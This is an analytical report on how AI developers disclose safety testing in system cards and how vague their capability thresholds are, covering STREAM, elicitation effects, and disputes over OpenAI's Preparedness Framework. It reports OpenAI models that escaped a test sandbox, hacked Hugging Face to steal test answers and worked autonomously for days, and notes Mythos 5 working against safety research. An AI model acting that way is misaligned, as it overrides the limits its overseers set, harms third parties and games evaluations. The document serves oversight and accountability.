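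The institute concluded that the period of internal use was "largely unassessed". That goes further than OpenAI's answer, which showed only that many employees were using the model before external testers had finished. OpenAI may have run its own tests earlier, and the external testers may have started before most employees had access. The institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before that use begins.

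The public has more reason to care about an unreleased coding agent than about an ordinary unreleased product, because inside an AI company the agent can run programs, reach the internet and work on the company's own security. OpenAI told the institute that a model with High cyber capability could plausibly succeed if it tried to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. It described a monitoring system that reads the full record of what its internal coding agents do, including their written reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious actions. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in July 2026 models in internal testing at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

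The 2023 commitments require reports only for public releases. A developer could use a dangerous model internally for months, publish the card on launch day and have a reporting lag of zero. If it never released the model, it would owe no card. The headline of the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a cancelled release. A safety process should sometimes lead a developer to cancel a release, but under release-based reporting, cancelling also removes the duty to disclose what the tests found.

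There are good reasons not to require a public system card before any employee uses a new model. Staff have to use a model to find out what it does. Developers also train many versions that they soon discard, and announcing each one would tell competitors what they were working on. The case for reporting is much stronger once the whole company can use a model, rather than only the people testing it.

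Developers could address this problem by reporting at fixed intervals instead of at each release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, which covered an unreleased model and new concerns about alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend. Reports at fixed intervals can still miss a model that enters internal use the day after a report comes out, so the interval has to be short compared with the time a model spends inside the company.

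## Missing details about how models were tested

Even when a system card is published on launch day, readers still have to rely on the developer's word if it contains little more than scores. Suppose a developer reports only that a new model got 60% on a biology test. Readers can't tell how virologists would score on the same test, how many tries the model had at each question, or whether it lost marks by refusing questions it could have answered.

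Outsiders can seldom rerun a dangerous capability evaluation, because the questions are often private and the developer may have tested a version of the model that it will never release. McCaslin and colleagues accept that even a very detailed report may not make a rerun possible. An informed reader can still judge from a good description whether the test supports the developer's conclusion, so it is fairer to expect a system card to allow that than to expect it to make the test repeatable.

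### The STREAM standard

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, has 28 criteria, in six groups, for a good description of how a model was tested. It covers chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but not experiments that compare people working with and without AI help.

Three criteria concern the threat. A developer should explain which danger the test addresses, state what score would be strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and include a sample question. McCaslin and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a small group of novices who have about $15,000 and want to make a dangerous pathogen but lack laboratory skills. A test of whether a model can work out why an experiment failed would be more relevant to that group than a test of textbook facts.

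Nine criteria cover how the test was built and marked, including the number of questions, the answer format and who wrote the answer key. If another AI model marks the answers, the developer should name it, because automatic graders sometimes favour answers from their own model family.

Under the three elicitation criteria, the developer should identify the version of the model it tested, state which safeguards were active, and describe the prompts, tools and number of attempts. The safeguards matter because someone may later bypass them and get the model to do much more than it did in testing.

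Another three cover the average and best scores, the margin of error, and the results under other conditions. In McCaslin and colleagues' hypothetical example, the model averages 47.3% under standard conditions. It reaches 63.7% when it has extra software support and more compute, and testers count the best of five answers.

Those figures mean little without a baseline, usually the performance of human experts. Five more criteria cover this baseline. The hypothetical experts average 62%, so the same model looks either well below them or level with them, depending on the test conditions. A developer should also report how hard the experts tried. The hypothetical experts had eight hours, $200 an hour and bonuses for high scores. Unmotivated experts would score lower, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

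The remaining five criteria are about interpretation, and a developer needs to meet them only once per report. They cover how long staff had to consider the results before release, whether anyone disagreed, and what evidence would have changed the conclusion. In the worked example, three of the eight people on a safety team dissent, each for a different reason, and the developer explains how it resolved the disagreement.

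A report earns half a point on a criterion for giving the minimum information and a full point for also giving all or most of the rest. McCaslin and colleagues hold that a report without full marks on every criterion does not give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests. This standard is severe, since a reader could learn a lot from a report that missed full marks on a few criteria. A developer also gets no credit for information that readers could find only outside the report.

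The score measures only the description of a test, so a developer could get full marks for a bad test by describing it honestly. A checklist can also invite empty answers, which McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent by replacing vague prompts with specific ones. For instance, instead of asking how the developer made the test, they asked about the experience of the people who wrote it.

### Three reports from spring 2025

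*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, then all three authors met to settle their differences, occasionally by vote. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report, for lack of time. The authors sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing.

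Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives (those about human graders, for example, don't apply if a model did the grading), which leaves 23 to count. Sixteen of these were met at least partly by one or more reports, including eight that were met in full by at least one. No report met the remaining seven, even partly. No developer printed a sample question, described its elicitation in enough detail, or stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusion about the model's abilities.

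Individual reports did much worse than the combined figure of 16. On each company's best-described test, OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. Quality also varied within a single report, as OpenAI's met only 8 of 22 on another o3 test.

The gap between the combined figure and the individual ones is the most useful result. For a virology test, Google DeepMind gave margins of error but left out the scores of human experts, which OpenAI and Anthropic gave without margins of error. Many of the omissions look like habit, because if one company can publish a detail without harm, its competitors usually can too.

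The missing expert scores made a real difference. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was better than they were but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues looked up how experts had done on the same six tests. Gemini beat them on three and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (On the virology test the comparison flatters the model, because the experts had taken a harder version.)

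Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons and how to turn an agent into one. It gave no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project.

Three people who helped write STREAM made the comparison, so they were judging the companies by their own standard, which did not exist when the companies wrote their reports. But they chose three of the most detailed reports available. Some other developers had published nothing on their leading models, or too little to score, so the results probably overstate how well the industry as a whole was reporting that spring.

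### One virology test, two formats

The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can find the fault in a laboratory procedure. In the o3 report, OpenAI showed that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59%. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify all the correct answers. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

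In the easier version, a model that is sure of one correct answer gets the mark even if it is confused about the others, while in the harder version a single mistake loses the mark. Suppose each question consists of five statements, and a model judges each one correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole question right with probability *q*⁵, which is about 35% at *q* = 0.81 and about 44% at *q* = 0.85. Real questions are less tidy, but this calculation shows how a small gain in knowledge can raise the score by nine points.

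A small gain is easy to miss in the other format. OpenAI used an early version of the test with about 350 questions, so a score of 59% has a standard error of between two and three percentage points. OpenAI gave no margin of error. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may also have reached its ceiling, although 59% would be a low ceiling.

OpenAI stated in the report that it had used the single-answer version, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. The version OpenAI used also had slightly different questions. But the report did not explain that the single-answer format was easier or how that might affect the comparison. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for another test, ProtocolQA, which it had made harder by removing the multiple-choice options. Without an explanation for the virology test, a biosecurity official could reasonably have concluded in April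 2025 that OpenAI's newest model was no better at virology than the last one.

### When the tester changes the score

Elicitation can affect scores even more than the format does. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests and its successor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores for the older model was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why, so readers could not tell whether there was a good reason, such as a different time limit.

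Meta had a similar problem with some of its cybersecurity tests. It used low scores on them to rule out dangerous abilities, but when other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that the model was not dangerous, but its tests had not shown this. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have thought Meta's method had worked.

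Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting one attempt. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A jump of that size is unsurprising, because a model with a 15% chance of success on each independent try would succeed at least once in eight tries about 73% of the time.

These striking cases do not establish how often developers elicit capabilities poorly, but they show that a score reported without its test conditions can misstate a model's capabilities by a factor of several. Because poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, the errors tend to be falsely reassuring.

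Safeguards can also make a model look less capable than it is, as SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* illustrates. One task was to design genetic sequences that would get past DNA sellers' screening programs. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI planned to release refused outright. A variant that OpenAI had not trained to refuse found a known way past one commercial program on the large majority of attempts, though the method would be inconvenient in practice. If SecureBio had reported only the refusal, readers might have thought that the model lacked the ability.

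### How common the omissions are

The 2025 comparison covered only biological risk, in three reports. Two broader surveys suggest that it is normal to describe testing in little detail well beyond biology, although neither survey focuses on system cards.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine points, each from 0 to 2. The reports did fairly well on what the testers had examined (an average of 1.25) and how (1.15). They did badly on the testers' access to the model and their resources, such as time and computing power (0.35), and only seven gave any information about these. They did worst on integrity (0.15), which covers how the developer chose and paid the testers and whether anyone had a conflict of interest. None of the reports explained when its findings would go out of date.

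Staufer and colleagues included reports by outside evaluators, which scored no better on integrity than those by developers. METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute all scored zero. Only three documents scored above zero, all from developers, and their information tended to be about people hired for human baselines rather than the main testers. The outside evaluators therefore left out facts that readers need to trust their evaluations.

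The survey uses a crude three-point scale and is older than most current cards. Its average scores for four Google DeepMind documents ranged widely, from 0.56 to 1.44, which suggests that the company had no fixed rule about what to include. Staufer and colleagues examined the safety policies of six developers, and none provided for disclosing the testers' access and resources.

In a more recent and much larger survey, *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 published results for more than 5,800 models. They checked whether each result was reported with a few basic settings, such as the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's output is. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the results. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these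 settings on average and developers supplied none.

The headline figure probably overstates developers' fault. The data come from public leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, so a setting published in a developer's card would count as missing if nobody copied it into the collection. Most of the benchmarks also measure general ability rather than danger. It is harder to dismiss the finding that only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairings had results from more than one party. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which different organisations had used the same measure. In just over half of them, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% limit, and readers need the test settings to work out why.

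### A longer card in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a STREAM scoring of a 2026 card, so it is hard to measure progress since the three reports from 2025. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex supports this, since it gives the number of attempts in the Cyber Range, how refusals were treated, and human experts' scores in biology.

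The most detailed outside review of a 2026 card is *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research organisation Simula. It compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula reviewed the documents and did not test the models.

The card is 319 pages long, but Simula concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of its best results. Some depended on Anthropic's own evaluation methods or internal testing software. Others needed very large amounts of computing power or settings that Anthropic does not offer to the public. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, but rated Anthropic above both companies for comparing its models with competitors' and for disclosing contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. However, Anthropic had stopped disclosing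 some details about contamination that it used to give.

Limited access to the models was another obstacle. Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to the public, so outsiders could not evaluate it, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. They could test Fable 5, but a safety filter blocked some questions. Testers then had to either count the question as a failure or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its ten tests, about 8% of the tasks went to the older model. Simula also reported a safeguard that lowered performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. A tester affected by it would get a lower score than Anthropic's and might not know why.

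When Simula published its review, Anthropic had shut down both models for all users in response to a US export control order, so for a while nobody outside the company could check its testing.

Simula also complained that one result in the card was easy to overlook. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to work against safety research tasks. Anthropic included this result, but in Simula's view it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers are short of time and often read evaluation reports only at a high level.

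Some newer cards do make it easier to follow changes. Two days after publication, Anthropic added a list of corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for the two models. In one correction about elicitation, Anthropic stated that Fable 5 had done best on a business simulation at "high" effort, not at "max" effort as the card had first stated. Anthropic also credited the Center for AI Safety, a research group, for its part in the virology test. OpenAI (2026) noted in the card for GPT-6 Astra that it had updated some alignment tests after publication and put the new results in an appendix.

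System cards remain difficult to compare from one year to the next. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that readers should not generally compare its latest scores with those in earlier cards, because its graders, test questions and policies change. OpenAI therefore runs the previous model through the new tests and publishes both sets of scores. This is a sound way to compare two consecutive models, but it does not help readers follow a risk over several years unless OpenAI also retests some older models.

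### Reasons for leaving details out

Developers have a serious reason to withhold some details, since a full account of a bioweapons test could help somebody build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked biosecurity experts which criteria might be dangerous, and changed or removed the ones the experts flagged.

The risk of helping attackers cannot explain most of the omissions in the 2025 reports. An attacker would learn nothing from the number of questions in a test, the margin of error or the qualifications of the human experts. In the Gemini case, the expert scores were already public in papers about the tests. Disclosing what result would have changed the developer's conclusion would also pose little danger.

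The argument for withholding details is stronger for sample questions and elicitation. A question about a particular pathogen could be hazardous, but Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI had already addressed this in 2024 by publishing questions with the sensitive parts removed. Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards should stay private. The number of attempts, the time limit and a general description of the tools would not help an attacker much, and are often the details readers most need.

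Some developers may also regard their elicitation methods as trade secrets. This is plausible for specialised software that gets unusually good work out of a model, but less plausible for basic choices. For example, the entire change in Google DeepMind's score came from counting several attempts, which every competitor knows how to do.

Developers also have good reason to keep test questions private to avoid contamination. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which will then do well by remembering the answers. But STREAM calls for only one sample question per test. Publishing one of the 33 questions in Anthropic's set would have exposed 3% of them, and Anthropic could have dropped that question from later rounds.

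Many developers share testing details privately with government institutes, and they can also reply that these institutes are better placed than the public to judge them. A government specialist with the full record can check more than someone reading a card. But these specialists often work under severe time pressure, and a small group of reviewers will miss things that a larger one would catch. Private sharing also gives the public no reason for confidence unless the institute reveals what it saw and what it thought. A developer could truthfully say it had shared its results with a government body even if that body had strong doubts about them.

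STREAM lets a developer leave a sensitive detail out of its report and still meet the criterion if it gives the detail to an independent third party and prints a statement from that party about what it received. Staufer and colleagues likewise recommend redacting confidential material. Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM rule in their comparison, and seven criteria still went unmet in all three reports. So none of the developers had used a third party's statement for those criteria, even though some already worked with government institutes. They can hardly be blamed for not following a standard that did not yet exist, but they have had this option since August 2025.

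Such a statement is only as reliable as the body that makes it. QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports, and a statement that an institute had "reviewed" some tests, without further detail, would provide no more assurance than that sign-off. A useful statement would include what material the institute saw, how long it had, which version of the model it could use, and whether it was free to disagree in public.

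SecureBio came close to this with GPT-5.6 Sol by publishing its own full report. It disclosed that OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for the tests and suggested ways to get the most out of the model, but that SecureBio kept control of the methods. SecureBio also published a result that OpenAI had little reason to publicize. After the limited release, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology requests in one of SecureBio's tests, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

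## Vague thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Even readers who know exactly how a developer tested a model cannot judge the decision to release it unless they know which results would have changed that decision. Capability thresholds should specify those results, but critics say many are so vague that no test result could clearly cross them.

The complaint covers three separate faults:

- The developer defines the threshold only in words, such as "meaningful" or "significant".
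- The developer runs tests but doesn't say what score would count as crossing the threshold.
- The rule about what must happen after a model crosses the threshold has two possible readings.

### Definitions without a measure

OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. "Meaningful" is unclear, although "counterfactual" fairly clearly refers to help that the novice could not have got otherwise. For example, reasonable people could disagree about whether a model provides meaningful assistance if it doubles a novice's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million.

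Anthropic's threshold for its AI Safety Level 3 protections had the same gap when the company applied them to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) describe the threshold as covering models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction.

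Google DeepMind's framework uses similar wording, calling for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group's own account by Gallagher, reports that a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that its further tests had confirmed the update was safe. Reasoning scores do not measure danger, and Google may have been right about the risk. But if an update that more than doubles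 such a score can still rely on its predecessor's published evaluations, the threshold for a "material" increase is very high.

OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical, has already caused a public argument. A model meets it if, without human help, it can build working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment, used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

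Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, asked safety experts whether this met the definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading it did, but conceded that "all severity levels" might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives the attacker deep control of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer the question directly. In September, it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical and said Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had therefore not rated the models that were involved as Critical, and its September post did not explain why.

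OpenAI has put a number in at least one threshold. A model is Critical for AI self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. The required speedup is clear, though people could argue about what counts as a generation. The drawback is that the company would discover it had crossed the threshold only months later, which is why OpenAI calls this a "lagging indicator".

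### From high scores to low ratings

Critics of the spring 2025 system cards argued that readers could not tell how developers got from test scores to a rating. The developers reported high scores on tests of dangerous knowledge, then stated that their models were below the threshold without saying what score would have led to the opposite conclusion.

OpenAI's report on o3 included four biology tests. OpenAI said o3 was close to saturating one of them, meaning that scores were too near the top to distinguish strong models from each other. On the other three, o3 equalled or beat human experts. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would have placed them in its High capability category. It did not explain how it distinguished a model on the cusp from one that had reached the High threshold.

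Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the hardest stages of making a weapon. The evidence it published was six multiple-choice tests. Reed and colleagues later found that the model had beaten human experts or was plausibly level with them on these tests. Google DeepMind could reasonably have thought that a model might outdo experts on such questions and still be of little use to a terrorist, but it did not state this position.

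Anthropic published more than either competitor. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3, and found that Anthropic gave more detail on each, including concrete thresholds. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and applied stronger safeguards. It placed the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 below the threshold for those safeguards, but mostly did not explain what its thresholds for individual tests meant or which tests led to this decision. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which does not establish that Sonnet 4 was safe.

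One of Anthropic's numerical thresholds puzzled Ho and Berg. Anthropic tested how much the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, and set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times the score of people with only the internet. The internet group scored 25%, so the threshold appears to be 125%. This could make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic did not give the range.

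The argument does not prove that any of these models was dangerous. A model can score well on a test of laboratory knowledge without being able to help someone build a weapon, and the developers also had unpublished evidence. But if they did not treat high scores as evidence that a model had reached the threshold, they must have had some other basis for claiming it was below, and they should have explained that basis in the reports.

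### What biology tests can settle

Ho and Berg of the research group Epoch AI looked at eight developers' testing for biological risk. They found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Four of the eight (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had, as far as Ho and Berg knew, published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

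In early 2023, AI models mostly scored below human experts on the public biology benchmarks. By June 2025, they clearly outscored the experts on most of them and were approaching perfect scores. Of the three public benchmarks that developers used most, only the Virology Capabilities Test still left much room for higher scores.

Some of the saturated tests were also poor measures of danger. ProtocolQA, for example, asks a model to find an error planted in a published laboratory procedure, but someone trying to make a pathogen could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg thought another common benchmark, WMDP, was closer to a science quiz than to practical work.

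Ho and Berg concluded that a low score on these tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is "highly ambiguous". There are two objections to treating a high score as evidence of danger. Making a weapon takes manual skill, which people learn by doing and which a written test can't measure. It also takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. They thought both objections had some force but neither ruled out the danger. Many people already have access to laboratories, for instance, and virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as a much bigger obstacle than other obstacles.

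The tests were therefore useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities in weak models, but by 2025 the leading models were too strong for this. Once a model beats the experts, the developer needs stronger evidence or has to admit that it doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in admitting this about Opus 4, even though the evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build bioweapons was not strong.

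Stronger evidence could come from trials in which novices do real laboratory work with and without a model's help. Ho and Berg suggested running these at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, because they cost too much to repeat for every release. Such trials would still overstate the danger if the task was too simple or the organisers provided equipment that a terrorist would have to find, and would understate it if they ended too soon or the volunteers were less motivated than a real attacker.

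### OpenAI's newer cards

OpenAI's 2026 system cards address part of this criticism. The GPT-5.3-Codex card links each of its three cybersecurity tests to a skill that a High rating requires. Three months earlier, OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High, and expected its models to cross that threshold soon.

The text of the GPT-5.3-Codex card still has no pass marks for the three cybersecurity tests. The omission matters because OpenAI wrote that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short of High on consistency. OpenAI linked consistency to CVE-Bench, on which the older model scored 87% and the new one 90%, but readers can't tell whether that test alone decided the matter. If it did, the pass mark was between those two scores. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so about three of 102 attempts separated a model that it had cleared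 from one that it treated as High. If OpenAI judged consistency partly by the Cyber Range, where the new model passed 12 scenarios and the older one passed eight, the difference was much more convincing.

The card does give a pass mark for one biology test, TroubleshootingBench. The mark is 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts, so it depends on roughly the third-best expert's score. The result could not have changed the rating, because OpenAI was already treating its recent models as High capability in biology.

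When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026, it gave evidence much closer to the definition. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. It had also found a way to go from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. These results plainly count towards the threshold. But the definition, which OpenAI's summary of the rating follows, requires exploits in "many" systems, and one browser and one operating system are a small sample.

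OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also sorts its tests by purpose, with separate sections for the tests behind the High and Critical ratings in biology and another for "additional informational assessments". This answers the complaint that readers could not tell which tests mattered. The distinction is useful because some of the newer tests are far from any threshold. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that OpenAI calls exploratory, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether the model can predict if experiments will support a hypothesis.

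### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented argument about a framework's wording began when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. That day, Fortune (2026) quoted a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". In the system card, OpenAI claimed only that it could not rule out a High capability. Either way, OpenAI accepted that it had to apply the safeguards that go with the rating.

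For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the framework requires, among other things, that OpenAI have strong safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. These safeguards are meant to protect against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put them in place, and argued that this broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

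OpenAI defended itself in a note in the card, which said that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that any model with High cybersecurity capability needed these safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when the capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quoted a spokesperson as saying the company was "confident in our compliance".

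Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous. Johnston called the case "especially embarrassing" because the law required so little: a company could choose its own plan and change it as necessary, as long as it followed the plan and was honest about it. The Midas Project added that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

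The words "in conjunction with" do appear in the OpenAI framework, but in a column that describes risks. There, OpenAI explains that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get around the company's monitoring. The next column lists what OpenAI must do about a High rating, and autonomy does not appear in its entry on misalignment.

OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule, because a model that can't work alone for long is unlikely to sabotage a company. But another table in the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that OpenAI might make to show that it is safe from a misaligned model. This suggests that OpenAI should make that claim in its safeguards report, where the Safety Advisory Group can examine the evidence, rather than use it as a reason to skip the report. The critics' reading is better, though the framework is so badly drafted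 that OpenAI's may be sincere.

OpenAI's evidence about autonomy was also weak. The company admitted in the card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Its spokesperson said internal experts had confirmed the results. But OpenAI also described the model's hacking results in the card as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and reported that a US government institute had seen the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. Together, these observations leave real doubt about whether the model could have mounted a long attack alone, though neither proves that it could.

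OpenAI assumed that the model had High capability in hacking because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model could not act autonomously because it had no evidence that it could. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the rule.

OpenAI wrote that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. Critics drew much of their case from this unusually frank admission.

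No regulator has publicly settled the question. In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and Nolan mentioned no finding against OpenAI when writing about the dispute again in July. By then, the models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnston argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "where are the safeguards now". OpenAI's answer about GPT-5.3-Codex could not excuse the company for these models. OpenAI later wrote that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the attack, which implies that they were not in place during the test in which it happened.

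### Weaker promises and rivals' conduct

A developer can also avoid a strict threshold by rewriting its framework. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had committed to pause if a model reached a given capability level without matching safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

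Karnofsky's account shows why vague thresholds and severe penalties work badly together. If crossing a threshold means stopping work while competitors continue, everyone involved has a reason to decide that the model has not crossed it, and a vague definition makes this easy. Dropping the commitment to pause may therefore make Anthropic's assessments more candid, because admitting that a model is dangerous now does less harm to the company, but the admission also commits the company to less. A clearer threshold, or an outside body to apply it, would have dealt with the same pressure without giving up the commitment.

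Gallagher is hardly neutral, as the Midas Project campaigns on this issue. But Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted the change in July 2024. They argued that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not accept promises that reduced their returns.

Under its framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first "rigorously" confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

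Such a clause has a reasonable justification. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a careless company's model, strict limits on OpenAI's model would inconvenience its customers and protect few people. The public announcement also constrains OpenAI. But the last condition sets OpenAI's minimum standard only slightly above that of its least careful competitor. If every developer adopted the same clause, one company's lapse could lower standards across the industry.

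The April 2025 revision that introduced the current thresholds also narrowed the framework. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a category of severe risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*) and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of topics for further research. It also removed the "low" and "medium" ratings, which had given readers a rough idea of how close a model was to High. OpenAI said these ratings had played no part in its decisions.

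The revision strengthened the framework elsewhere, for example by covering the risk that a model used inside the company might turn against it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post from that month, called the new version "clearly better but underspecified" and objected that its sections on safeguards generally did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

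OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that Astra might have reached that level. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as future work. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical using the old definition.

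Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model rated Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, continued with smaller experiments, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. These restrictions were substantial, but OpenAI had imposed and lifted most of them by the time it rated Astra Critical, so the requirement to halt had little effect.

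### The case for thresholds in words

Developers have good reasons to be wary of numerical thresholds. A number can look more exact than it is. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. According to Gallagher, a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. A model that lies 49% of the time is not much more trustworthy than one that lies 51% of the time, but the rule allows the first to be deployed and blocks the second. A published limit can also tempt a developer to adjust a model until it just passes.

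Tests also become outdated quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking challenges in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. A threshold of 60% might have seemed safely out of reach in August, but the newer model would have exceeded it by November. Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a replacement test from more recent ones.

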